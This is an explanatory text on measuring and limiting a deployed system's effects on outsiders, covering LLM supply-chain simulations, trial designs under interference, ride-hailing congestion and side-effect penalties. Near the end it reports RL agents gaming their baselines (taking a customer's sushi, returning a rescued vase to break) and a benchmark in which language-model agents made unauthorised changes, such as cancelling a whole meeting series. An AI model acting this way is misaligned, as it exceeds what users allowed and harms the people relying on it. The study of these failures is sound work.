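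The orders differed from game to game even when customers bought exactly four units every week. The differences grew over time and were larger at the distributor and factory than at the retailer. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". They tried running the model 10 or 100 times for each decision and using its most common answer, but this didn't make the orders more consistent. They suggest that the model makes systematic errors, such as failing to account for goods already on the way.

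A spending limit worked better. It cut the variation between Qwen's games from 26% to 12% and the highest cost by 45%. The effect on average cost is less clear, since Long and colleagues report a reduction of 3% in one place and 22% in another. The limit was twice the total customer demand, which a real firm wouldn't know in advance. A firm that set the limit too low couldn't respond to a genuine rise in sales.

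In the joint training shown in the table, one model learned from simulated experience in all four roles. Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, and the chain run by these models did worse than one run by untrained Qwen. They conclude that optimising each stage locally doesn't produce coordination. That may be true, but their best joint version also scored each decision by the later costs of the role that made it. Its improvement could therefore have come from learning about all four roles, so the result doesn't show that a firm needs to put the whole chain's cost in the objective.

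### Does sharing information help?

In the same experiments, telling all four agents what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped an older model, GPT-4o mini, but the newer models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's figure alone.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, shared stock levels and backlogs instead. They ran 32 games of 20 periods for each combination of DeepSeek or GPT models. Sharing reduced the variance of orders in all four single-model teams. Without sharing, giving a stronger model to only the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that firm's costs but raised the chain's total costs. A firm that upgrades its own software could report a saving while its trading partners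 pay more.

The agents' instructions also affect the results. In a 24-period version of the game in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), agents told to avoid risk ordered too much and produced the largest swings.

These experiments assume that firms tell the truth. *Sharing is caring* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2026) dropped that assumption for a factory and a retailer that learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score). The factory could report its real stock, lie or say nothing. Honesty helped both firms when demand was low. When demand was high, the total score was best if the factory always lied, but only by about 1% over silence or honesty. With such a small gap and only ten repetitions, this is weak evidence that lying helps the chain, but it is still a good reason to simulate what each firm gains from misreporting before building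 a system that relies on shared data.

### Why a simulation can mislead

A model that fits last year's data can still fail under new conditions. Arief found that the severity of the bullwhip effect differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand and real semiconductor sales under the same ordering rule. Testing the rule only on artificial data would not have revealed this difference. Fitting old records also helps little when the number of users changes. The delayed electricity price, for example, became unstable only after enough homes had smart chargers.

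The people and software in a simulation may also behave differently after deployment. Depot managers override schedules, firms learn what they can gain by misreporting, and suppliers update their models. A carrier that simulates one version of a learned planner should repeat the test before installing the next version.

Language models have important limits as a way to simulate people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave eleven models the tasks from nine laboratory experiments. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of people's responses. That spread can determine the result. If 500 drivers leave home at 7:45 and 500 at 8:15, the road may stay clear, but a simulation in which all 1,000 leave at 8:00 will produce a jam, even though the average departure time is the same.

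In the beer game, only two of the eleven models that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced the human finding that sharing stock information steadies orders. Their results seem to contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, partly because they used a stricter statistical standard. Three of Jiang's four teams would also have failed that standard on the rank test that Jiang and colleagues report. The set-up mattered too, because DeepSeek-V3 reproduced the effect clearly in Jiang's version but not in Zhang's. An analyst who wants to use language models in place of shoppers or drivers should first check them against real people doing the same task.

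Missing links between systems are the hardest modelling errors to detect. If a depot's model leaves out the electricity used by neighbours, such as a bakery, thousands of simulation runs will show that starting thirty chargers at six o'clock is safe, even if it isn't. More runs reduce the effect of chance but don't correct the omission.

### Testing a model on a known incident

The analyst can check for such omissions by simulating a well-documented incident. Suppose the depot actually overloaded the substation one morning last winter. The analyst sets the model to the conditions at midnight, using only information available then, and adds the grid operator's request. The simulated overload should occur soon after six, at about the recorded load.

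The simulated overload should also have the same cause as the real one. To check this, the analyst can remove the neighbours' morning demand from the model. The overload should then disappear. If the breaker still opens, the model has probably reproduced the incident by chance.

The same model must then predict no overload for ordinary nights, including some when the operator made a long request and nothing went wrong. Otherwise, a model that predicts an overload every cold morning would pass.

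An analyst can't test a model on an incident already used to adjust it. For example, an engineer could fit a model of Virginia's data centres to the 2024 disconnections and then see whether it predicts those of 2026.

A new depot has no past incidents to check the model against. The carrier could use records from a similar site, or pause ten chargers for an hour on a mild night, when the substation has plenty of spare capacity, and compare the load after they restart with the model's prediction.

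## Measuring effects on others in trials and after deployment

Pausing ten chargers for an hour works as a small trial because the carrier can measure the whole load on the substation. Most trials compare people instead. An ordinary randomised test gives a new system to users chosen at random and compares their results with those of users who didn't get it. Random selection makes the two groups alike in other ways, so any difference between them should come from the system.

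This reasoning fails when both groups share a road, a market or a power line, because the system can then change the results of both. Statisticians call this interference, which means that treating some participants affects the outcomes of the others.

### A successful test that makes traffic worse

Suppose 1,000 drivers use the same roads every morning, and a navigation company gives new routes to 100 randomly chosen drivers among them. Those 100 save 3 minutes each. Their new routes feed into a road also used by the other 900, who lose half a minute each.

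The company measures a benefit of 3.5 minutes per driver, the gap between the two groups. But the 100 drivers save 300 minutes in total and the 900 in the control group lose 450, so total travel time rises by 150 minutes. This figure of 3.5 minutes includes the harm to the control group as part of the benefit. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because it would only make the company more confident of the same figure.

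Let *p* be the share of drivers with new routes, *a*(*p*) the average change in their travel time, and *b*(*p*) the average change for everyone else. The test estimates *a*(*p*) − *b*(*p*), but the average change over all drivers is

$$p\,a(p)+(1-p)\,b(p)$$

which here is 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.15 minutes longer per driver. A city deciding whether to allow a full launch needs *a*(1), and a test on 10% of drivers doesn't measure that.

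If every further 10% of drivers with new routes adds another half minute to everybody's trip, the results look like this:

| Share with new routes | Their trips | Other drivers' trips | Benefit the test reports | Change in total time (driver-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 minutes shorter | 0.5 minutes longer | 3.5 minutes | +150 |
| 50% | 1 minute shorter | 2.5 minutes longer | 3.5 minutes | +750 |
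| 90% | 1 minute longer | 4.5 minutes longer | 3.5 minutes | +1,350 |
| 100% | 1.5 minutes longer | (none left) | No comparison possible | +1,500 |

Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose an app moves 20 of the 1,000 drivers off a jammed road. Their trips each take half a minute longer, while the 980 drivers who stay each save a tenth of a minute. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the new routes make trips 0.6 minutes longer, although total travel time falls by 88 driver-minutes.

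### Randomising whole areas

The company could instead choose half of the towns at random and give the new routes to every driver in them. Drivers who share a road would then mostly get the same treatment, so comparing the two groups of towns estimates the effect of full adoption on a town.

The cost is that the company now needs many towns, since drivers in one town have the same weather and roadworks. If *n* towns each have *m* drivers, and a fraction *r* of the variation in travel times comes from differences between towns, the trial is worth about

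$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent drivers. With 20 towns of 1,000 drivers and *r* = 0.05, that is 393 drivers rather than 20,000.

With very few towns, the result may be due to chance. If the company treats two towns out of four and the routes have no effect, the treated towns will still be the two fastest one time in six. If it treats four out of eight, they will be the four fastest one time in 70.

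Traffic also crosses town borders. If full adoption adds 1.5 minutes to trips in the treated towns and half a minute in the untreated towns next door, comparing the two understates the harm as 1 minute. Using towns that are far apart reduces this error but leaves fewer to choose from.

Some areas have too few users to affect one another. Few neighbours in Alberta had electric cars, so Bailey and colleagues used hypothetical transformers there. But each of the two groups that received payments had seven of these transformers, a small number for judging how much the results would vary from street to street.

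### Switching the system on and off

In a switchback trial, everyone in the area gets the new system for some periods and the old one for others, in an order the experimenter controls. The trial compares the same roads and drivers with the system on and off, so it needs only one city. It estimates the combined short-run effect on users and non-users.

Arora and Kreidieh used this design for Google's rerouting experiment in ten US cities, alternating daily between the usual and modified routing. The modified version added a penalty to busy road segments, a rule change that didn't require training a new model. Randomising individual trips would have worked poorly because drivers who stayed on the busy roads benefited when others left, as in the example with 20 diverted drivers.

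The main weakness is carry-over, which occurs when one period affects the next. Suppose a system shortens trips by 2 minutes, but queues take time to adjust, so the saving is 1 minute for the first hour after the system is switched on or off. A company that switches every two hours records an average saving of 1.5 minutes while the system is on and 0.5 while it is off. It reports a benefit of 1 minute, half the true figure. Ignoring the first hour after every switch gives the right answer but discards half the data.

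*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits the statistician William Cochran with the first formal discussion of carry-over, in 1939. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how carry-over affects the length of trials in systems where the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. To halve its error, a trial has to run four times as long if there is no carry-over, but eight times as long under the standard design if there is. Discarding the data from a well-chosen period after each switch reduces this to a little over four times.

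*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a method for finding out how long carry-over lasts by running a series of trials. Google's daily switching gave queues a night to clear, but it wouldn't have removed carry-over in drivers' memories. Someone who discovers a pleasant back road on Monday may take it again on Tuesday without the app's advice.

Switchbacks also produce less evidence than the size of the data set suggests. A 60-day trial that switches once a day and records speeds every five minutes has 17,280 readings per road but only 60 assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of readings alone can't show whether such a trial can detect an effect. It also provides a test for anticipation, as when people put off a trip because they know the system will be on tomorrow.

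Switchback experiments don't suit every system. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists high switching costs, strong carry-over, rapid change and complex interactions between regions among the reasons to avoid the design. The carrier could switch between two route planners from day to day, but not between two warehouses.

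### Varying the share between areas

The company could also give the new routes to 10% of drivers in some towns, 50% in others, 90% in a third group and nobody in the rest. It would choose the drivers at random within each town. It could then measure the harm to non-users directly by comparing drivers without the new routes across towns. In the invented case, their trips would be half a minute longer in the 10% towns and 4.5 minutes longer in the 90% towns than in towns where nobody had the new routes. The design also shows how the total effect changes with adoption.

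This design needs even more towns than the all-or-nothing version, because 20 towns divided between four shares leave only five for each. Drivers may also pass the new routes on to friends in the control group, and traffic still crosses town borders. If the highest share tested is 50%, the company has to guess the effects at higher shares.

Researchers can combine designs to learn more from a few towns, for instance by changing each town's share every week. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* describes a family of designs that can detect spillovers by randomising over several dimensions at once, such as users and time. But changing the share brings back the problem of carry-over.

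### Volunteers are a poor guide to everyone else

A trial that handles interference well can still produce the wrong result if only enthusiasts take part. Bailey and colleagues recruited their 202 cars through social media and other advertising, in the territory of a utility with more than 600,000 customers.

Burlig and colleagues avoided this by randomising nearly all the electric-car owners they could identify at a Californian utility, most of whom had shown no interest in a trial. They measured the effect of an offer. If the offer affects only those who accept it, that effect is the share of people who accept multiplied by the average effect on them. For managed charging, which used a conventional scheduling program, they could rule out even a modest effect on electricity use across everyone who received the offer. Offering households a tariff that cost 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour in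 peak hours and 5 cents less at other times also had no detectable effect.

Low enrolment is especially damaging when the benefit depends on neighbours also joining. At the highest payment, 4.6% of households joined. If ten such households share a transformer and decide independently, there is a 62% chance that none joins and only a 7% chance that two or more do. The software would therefore rarely have two cars to coordinate on the same transformer, even if it worked well for volunteers.

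### San Francisco without ride-hailing

Many services spread through a city before anyone runs a trial, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, did this for Uber and Lyft in San Francisco. They compared late 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing, with late 2016, when it accounted for 15% of vehicle trips within the city.

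Uber's and Lyft's apps showed the positions of free cars. Researchers collected these positions every five seconds for six weeks and treated a car's disappearance as a pickup and its return as a drop-off. Traffic speeds came from GPS data. Erhardt and colleagues then estimated what traffic would have been in 2016 without Uber and Lyft. They used a version of the city's travel model that left out ride-hailing and simulated residents' trips from the population, jobs and road network of 2016.

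Congestion had grown more than this model predicted. Across about 7,000 combinations of road and time of day, the gap was larger where there was more ride-hailing. On average, each ride-hailing car replaced about 0.31 of another car, so it added a net 0.69 cars to traffic. Each pickup or drop-off disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds on major arterial roads and 79 seconds on minor ones.

| Change from 2010 to 2016 on weekdays | With ride-hailing | Modelled without it |
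|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-miles | +13% | +7% |
| Hours of delay | +62% | +22% |
| Average speed | −13% | −4% |

In 2016, ride-hailing therefore added about 5% to traffic and 33% to delay. The difference is plausible because travel time rises steeply on a busy road. The analysis used a standard formula for this:

$$T=T_0\left[1+\alpha\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

*T*<sub>0</sub> is the travel time on an empty road, *V* the traffic and *C* the road's capacity. With a β of 4, a common textbook value, 5% more cars add about 22% to each car's delay. Since there are also 5% more cars, total delay rises by 28%. Much of the ride-hailing was downtown, where the roads were already full.

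The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, which employs some of the same researchers, attributed about half of the rise in congestion to ride-hailing. Uber replied that the analysis ignored the growth in tourism and freight deliveries, according to KQED's *City analysis Uber Lyft are biggest contributors to slowdown in S.F. traffic*. Lyft repeated the point about deliveries after the 2019 paper, according to The Star's *Ridesharing companies worsened congestion in San Francisco* (2019).

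The tourism objection is weak. Visitor numbers rose by 22%, but Erhardt and colleagues calculate that this would add at most 1% to trips within the city beyond what the model already included, and many visitors walk or take public transport. Their answer on freight is less complete. The model includes lorry traffic that grows with employment, but not a shift to online shopping, which they had no data to measure. Parcel vans could explain the result only if they had increased on the same roads and at the same hours as ride-hailing. Freight is an unlikely explanation for the disproportionately large effect in the evening, when fewer vans are delivering, but the objection is stronger for the daytime estimate.

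Uber and Lyft later published their own study, which found that they accounted for up to 13.4% of vehicle-miles in San Francisco County, according to KTVU's *San Francisco County hardest hit by congestion from ride-hailing*. This share of traffic doesn't show how much delay the companies caused, partly because some of those miles replaced trips in private cars.

### Other cities, other answers

Researchers can also study places where a service suddenly stopped. The economist Matthew Tarduno chose Austin, Texas, because Uber and Lyft had left the city and it had good traffic data. In Streetsblog LA's *Talking Headways Podcast Less Congestion After Ride Hailing Cessation* (2021), he explains that a simple before-and-after comparison between 2010 and 2016 couldn't identify the cause of changes in congestion, because too much else changed, including the end of a recession and the expansion of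 Amazon. Travel times fell in three Indian cities when ride-hailing drivers went on strike, according to *The Impact of Ride-Hailing Services on Congestion*.

British Columbia did not allow ride-hailing until January 2020. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) compares Vancouver's congestion after ride-hailing arrived with that of a weighted mix of cities whose past traffic resembled Vancouver's. It finds no statistically significant effect on congestion and concludes that the effect is probably small in mid-sized North American cities. However, the interval runs from a 6.1% decrease to a 20.7% increase, so the study does not rule out a large increase in congestion.

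*Do Ride-Hailing Services Worsen Freeway Congestion and Air Quality?* (Krishnamurthy and Ngo, 2024) found less weekday freeway congestion in the average California county after Uber arrived, although the improvement came at off-peak times. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) reports that published estimates of ride-hailing's effect on travel time range from −4.5% to +29.0%, with an average close to zero.

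The San Francisco estimate is good evidence for San Francisco, a dense city with plenty of public transport that people can give up for a car. It would be a mistake to apply that estimate to a small town by default, or to apply the average effect of zero to San Francisco. None of these studies separates the effect of the matching software from the effects of cheap fares or a larger supply of drivers.

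### Effects that arrive after the trial

A trial can't measure effects at adoption levels it never reaches. Google's experiment changed under 2% of trips, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if 30% changed. In the simulation of Rome by Cornacchia and colleagues, some navigation services reduced emissions at low adoption but raised them at high adoption.

Full adoption in a few towns doesn't solve this if the towns are part of a larger market. An electricity supplier could put smart chargers in every home in twenty small towns without moving the national price. The trial would miss any price swings that begin only when millions of homes respond.

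Other effects are slow. Hall suggests that people change how they travel almost at once, but that car ownership may take three to five years to respond, and land use may take decades. He gives the example of a woman who sells her car and takes the bus because she can now call a ride in an emergency. On a day when she calls one, a short study would record that ride-hailing took a passenger from public transport. But without the service, she would have kept her car and driven every day, so its long-run effect was to move her from driving to public transport.

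A company can detect some slow effects by launching a system across areas in random order and leaving the last few areas without it for a year or two as a comparison. The comparison ends once those areas get the system. Until then, they go without any benefits, and competitors may launch there anyway.

### Monitoring after launch

There is no settled method for monitoring a deployed system's effects on others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues the difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment. According to NIST, the catalogue consists of gaps, barriers and open questions drawn from three workshops with practitioners and a literature review.

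The carrier can still write a useful plan on one page. The people whose domain is at risk should choose and keep the measures, since the carrier's own figures on cost and punctuality would look fine while the buses ran late. These limits are invented:

| Measure | Who keeps it | Limit agreed before launch | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation load, every minute | Grid company | 950 kilowatts | Some chargers stop automatically |
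| Bus delays near the depot, compared with similar streets | Bus company | 1 minute longer, two weeks in a row | The planner avoids the street in rush hour |
| Vans passing the school gate from 8 to 9 am | School | Five on any day | The old routes return the next morning |
| Lorries at the warehouse at night | Council | 20 a night, averaged over a month | The carrier moves deliveries to the day |

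Agreeing on the limits beforehand stops the carrier from deciding, once the buses are late, that a minute's delay is acceptable. The limits also have to allow for chance. If the carrier checks five measures a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of weeks will produce at least one, and people will soon ignore the alarms. Requiring the same measure to exceed its limit two weeks in a row cuts this to less than one false alarm a year, if the weeks are independent. Waiting for a second week is reasonable for bus delays but not for the substation, which can overload in a minute.

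The plan should name a manager, and a deputy for weekends, who can turn the planner off without the sales department's permission. They should also rehearse the rollback, because going back can cause damage too. The carrier's old schedule started charging all forty vans at midnight and overloaded the substation, so a rollback has to restore the old routes without restoring that schedule. A rollback also can't undo commitments such as a ten-year warehouse lease.

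Whether or not the law requires it to report, the carrier should keep records that would let an outsider work out later what effects the planner had. It should record measurements from before the launch, the version and settings in use each day, the areas where the planner was running, the routes it recommended and the routes drivers took. It should also record roadworks, price changes and new competitors. Without such records, researchers in San Francisco had to infer ride-hailing trips from when cars disappeared from an app.

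If the bus company's limit is exceeded and there is no emergency, the carrier can restore the old routes in half of its districts, chosen at random, and compare bus delays for a few weeks. If delays fall only where the old routes are back, the planner was probably responsible. If delays don't fall anywhere, something else may be causing them, or the drivers may have learned the new routes and kept using them.

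## Changing the objective, the price or the rules

Once the carrier knows that its planner delays the buses, it could abandon the planner, but it would lose the savings. The alternatives are to change what the planner optimises, the prices it responds to, or the rules that the carrier and its neighbours have to follow.

### Adding the harm to the objective

Nokhiz and colleagues write an objective that includes outsiders in this general form:

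$$f_p(x)=f(x)+\gamma E^-(x)-\delta E^+(x)$$

Here *f(x)* is the operator's original cost, *E*<sup>−</sup> measures the harm to outsiders, and *E*<sup>+</sup> measures the benefit to them. The weights γ and δ convert both into the units of the objective, such as euros.

Suppose a freight planner can send a load by lorry for €1,000, which emits 900 kg of carbon dioxide, or by rail for €1,060, which emits 300 kg. Rail costs €60 more and avoids 0.6 tonnes, so the planner switches only if γ is above €100 a tonne.

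| Penalty per tonne | Lorry's score | Rail's score | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 1,000 | 1,060 | Lorry |
| €80 | 1,072 | 1,084 | Lorry |
| €120 | 1,108 | 1,096 | Rail |

With a penalty of €80, the company can truthfully advertise that its planner "takes carbon into account", although every load still goes by road. A buyer or regulator should therefore ask how many decisions the penalty has changed.

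Nokhiz and colleagues suggest raising or lowering the weights as evidence about the harm comes in. They also add taxes and subsidies to the objective at a later stage, which risks counting the same harm twice. Suppose the company and the government both value the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €60. If the company keeps its own €60 penalty after the government introduces a €60 tax, the planner treats each tonne as costing €120. It then spends €60 on rail to avoid 0.6 tonnes of emissions, which would do €36 of harm. The company can avoid this by subtracting the tax from its own penalty.

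Some harms can't be valued in euros in a way everyone would accept. Nokhiz and colleagues ask how to weigh an hour lost on a road-building project against a household that has to move. Their framework makes such conflicts visible, but they don't claim it resolves them.

### Penalties and hard limits

The company could instead set a limit and let the planner minimise cost within it. In Nokhiz and colleagues' example of hiring software, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. A limit suits that case because few people would accept discrimination in exchange for a better average score.

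When costs are known, a penalty on emissions and a limit on them can produce the same plan. Suppose ten loads have the same emissions as before, but rail costs €12 extra for the first, €24 for the second, and so on up to €120 for the tenth. With a penalty of €110 a tonne, it is worth paying up to €66 to move a load to rail, so five loads switch and total emissions are 6,000 kg. The same five loads switch under a limit of 6,000 kg.

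If the extra cost of rail then rises by half, only three loads are still worth moving to rail under the penalty, and emissions rise to 7,200 kg. Under the limit, emissions stay at 6,000 kg, but the company pays €270 extra for rail instead of €180. So a penalty sets the most the company will pay to avoid a tonne of emissions, while a limit sets the amount of emissions.

The economist Martin Weitzman compared setting a price with setting a limit in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). When the cost of reducing a harm is uncertain, a limit tends to work better if the damage rises steeply with the amount, and a price if the damage rises gradually. The depot's substation needs a limit, because charging one more van can cut off the bakery's power. A price works better for carbon, because each extra tonne does about as much damage as the one before.

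A limit can also be impossible to meet. If a strike stops the trains, ten lorries will emit 9,000 kg and the planner won't find any plan within the 6,000 kg limit. Someone in a hurry may then switch the limit off and forget to restore it. It is safer to let the planner exceed the limit at a very high penalty and alert a manager each time. Exceeding the substation's limit wouldn't be acceptable, so the planner should leave some vans uncharged instead.

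### Side effects nobody has listed

Both methods require someone to know about the harm beforehand. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to make agents avoid unlisted side effects by penalising unnecessary changes in general.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

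$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

The reward *r* is for doing the task, and *d* measures how far the new state of the world, *s*, differs from a baseline state, *s*′. The weight β must be large enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

An agent can interfere with other people if its baseline is the world as it was at the start, which is the obvious choice. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes the sushi off the belt because the customer's meal would change the world from its starting state.

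Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent matches the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. They simulate what would follow in each case to catch delayed damage.

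To measure the difference, they use relative reachability:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

*R(x; y)* is how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S* is the set of all states. If the agent could still have reached all 100 possible states had it done nothing, and its action puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible change. Agents using it pushed a box into a corner, where they could never move it again, because moving it anywhere else carried the same penalty.

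Relative reachability with the one-step baseline did well in the sushi, vase and box tests. These took place in tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues set β by trying eight values in each test and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A freight company couldn't set β this way because it has no such score. If it had one, it could put the score directly into the objective.

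### A harder test

Attainable utility preservation is a related method that measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

*Q<sub>i</sub>* is the score that the agent could eventually get on an extra goal *i*. The formula compares this score after the agent takes action *a* with the score after it does nothing (∅), and penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

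Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested this in SafeLife, a game in which coloured cells live or die according to simple rules. The agent earned points for building grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which its reward ignored. They used one extra goal, generated by a neural network that had no information about which cells mattered.

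| Task | Side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are impressive for an agent that nobody told about green cells, but they vary a lot between tasks. An agent with a cruder penalty, for any change from the starting state, disturbed fewer green cells in two of the tasks but usually earned no reward in the last one. Turner and colleagues mostly tested agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more environments. The agent also stopped moving when the penalty was large enough.

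### Whose options count

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both protect the agent's own options. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer use it, so the penalty also happens to protect the vase's owner. But when the carrier's lorries wake people at night, the lorries can still go everywhere they could before, so these methods might not penalise the noise.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other people's prospects to the agent's reward. "Caring coefficients" set how much each person counts, starting from zero for a selfish agent. In one version, the agent is penalised for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gets no credit for leaving them better off.

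Suppose stopping at a bus stop saves a van €10, costs the bus passengers €6 in lost time and saves a nearby shopkeeper €8. If effects on other people count double, the full version scores the stop at 10 − 12 + 16 = 14, so the van stops. The version that counts only other people's losses scores it at 10 − 12 = −2, so the van drives on, because the shopkeeper's gain no longer offsets the passengers' loss.

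The agent still needs to know what others value, or at least have a probability for each possibility. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) instead has the agent assume that others share some of its own rewards. A delivery planner could then assume that people living beside the warehouse want parcels delivered as early as possible, even if the work disturbs their sleep.

Later methods differ in whether they put the task or the people affected first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns training neural networks to care for others, contrasts its method with an earlier one that puts the assigned task first. The earlier method reduces side effects only within a "slack", the loss of performance the agent's owner will accept. With a slack of 5%, the freight planner could spend up to €1,050 on a load, so it would never choose rail at €1,060. The 2026 method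 first sets a limit on harm, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within it. If the limit were 500 kg per load, the planner would choose rail even at €2,000.

The one-step baseline is also still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) includes it in a penalty that applies only to harmful changes.

### From grid worlds to office software

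By 2026, researchers were also studying the side effects of language models that use email, calendars and other software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this work to the earlier research on reinforcement learning. It describes several external programs that guard such models, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks, such as moving one meeting in a series. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change that the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling the whole series. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, although all of them completed most of the tasks. Many of the failures came from unclear requests, where the models often guessed despite instructions to ask. When the request was clear and the model achieved the goal, it also did something unauthorised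 4.1% of the time.

This benchmark measures whether a model stays within its permissions, not whether it causes harm, so a model allowed to send thirty vans past a school would pass if it sent all thirty.

The grid-world methods are unlikely to work on freight or electricity as they stand. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and forty vans with ten possible battery levels each have 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, even without traffic. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that both methods needed more research before use in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues made progress on this the following year, but the game they used has no customers or prices.

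"Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for a system that other people depend on. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee. Similarly, a power grid might black out if its scheduling software did nothing, so almost anything else the software did would look harmless in comparison.

Much of the harm in transport is reversible. A traffic jam that makes 3,000 people late clears by lunchtime and leaves every road as reachable as before, so the version of relative reachability that penalises only irreversible changes would give it no penalty. For now, a carrier will get more from asking the bus company how its vans affect the buses than from any general penalty on side effects.

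### Charging for each tonne or capping the total

An operator can set a low emissions penalty or none, whereas a government can impose a price on everyone. But a price per tonne does not limit total emissions. At €120 a tonne, the freight planner sends every load by rail, and 1,000 loads emit 300 tonnes. If orders triple, emissions rise to 900 tonnes, as much as the original 1,000 loads would have emitted by lorry.

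The invented haulier shows how high a carbon price might have to be. Its route planner cut the price of a delivery from €500 to €460 and fuel use from 100 litres to 90. Burning 90 litres of diesel emits about 0.24 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a charge of €50 a tonne would add €12 to the price. With an elasticity of −1, orders would still grow from 1,000 to about 1,059 a month. To keep orders at 1,000, the charge would have to be about €167 a tonne, enough to cancel the €40 price cut.

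Even that charge wouldn't limit the total if demand grew for another reason. If a new shopping centre adds 10% to orders, fuel use rises from 90,000 litres to 99,000.

Under a cap, the government issues a fixed number of allowances, and companies must hold one for each tonne they emit. If the cap allows the haulier and its customers emissions equivalent to 90,000 litres of fuel, the shopping centre leads to a higher allowance price rather than more fuel use. Deliveries would have to cost €550 to keep orders at 1,000, so allowances would rise to about €375 a tonne. In a scheme with many industries, the price would rise less, because another company could probably cut emissions more cheaply.

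A cap therefore prevents rebound in the emissions it covers if it is tight enough to affect behaviour. But customers don't get the cheaper deliveries the planner made possible. The €40 goes to whoever sells the allowances, which could make a strict cap unpopular unless the government returns the money.

If the carrier cuts its emissions by 35 tonnes under a binding cap and sells the spare allowances, another company can emit those 35 tonnes. The planner has made the cap cheaper to meet, but the carrier can't claim to have reduced total emissions unless someone cancels the allowances or the government lowers the cap.

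### What escapes the price

Companies can avoid a local price or cap on emissions by moving work elsewhere. Suppose a computing company would pay €8,000 for 100 tonnes of emissions, but can run the same jobs in a region without the charge for an extra €3,000. Moving the jobs saves it €5,000. If the second region's grid is dirtier and the jobs now cause 130 tonnes, reported emissions fall by 100 tonnes in the first region, but global emissions rise by 30 tonnes.

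Kunkel and colleagues warn that digital service providers could evade carbon prices in this way. They propose extending carbon border adjustments, which charge importers for emissions abroad, to computer hardware and digital services. The adjustments would be harder to apply to services than to steel, because a customer can't see which data centre processed a request, and the provider can change it from one minute to the next.

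They also argue that carbon prices have been too low to encourage sustainable practices in AI. A single request to a language model has a nearly negligible impact, so a carbon price would barely change its cost. Few companies would voluntarily limit requests, however large the total becomes.

Harm within the city can also fall outside the rules. If the carrier bans its vans from the street outside the school, they may pass a nursery in the next street instead. A carbon cap does not limit noise, or nitrogen dioxide beside the warehouse.

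### Sharing a limit

The depot and a bus garage on the same substation can each follow the rules and still overload it together. Suppose the neighbours use 620 kilowatts at midnight, which leaves 380. If the network company tells both the depot and the garage that 380 kilowatts are free, they could together draw 760.

Giving the buses and the vans a fixed limit of 190 each is safe but wasteful. If the buses finish charging at two o'clock, the vans still can't use the buses' half. A common operator that receives requests from both could give the vans the full 380 from then on.

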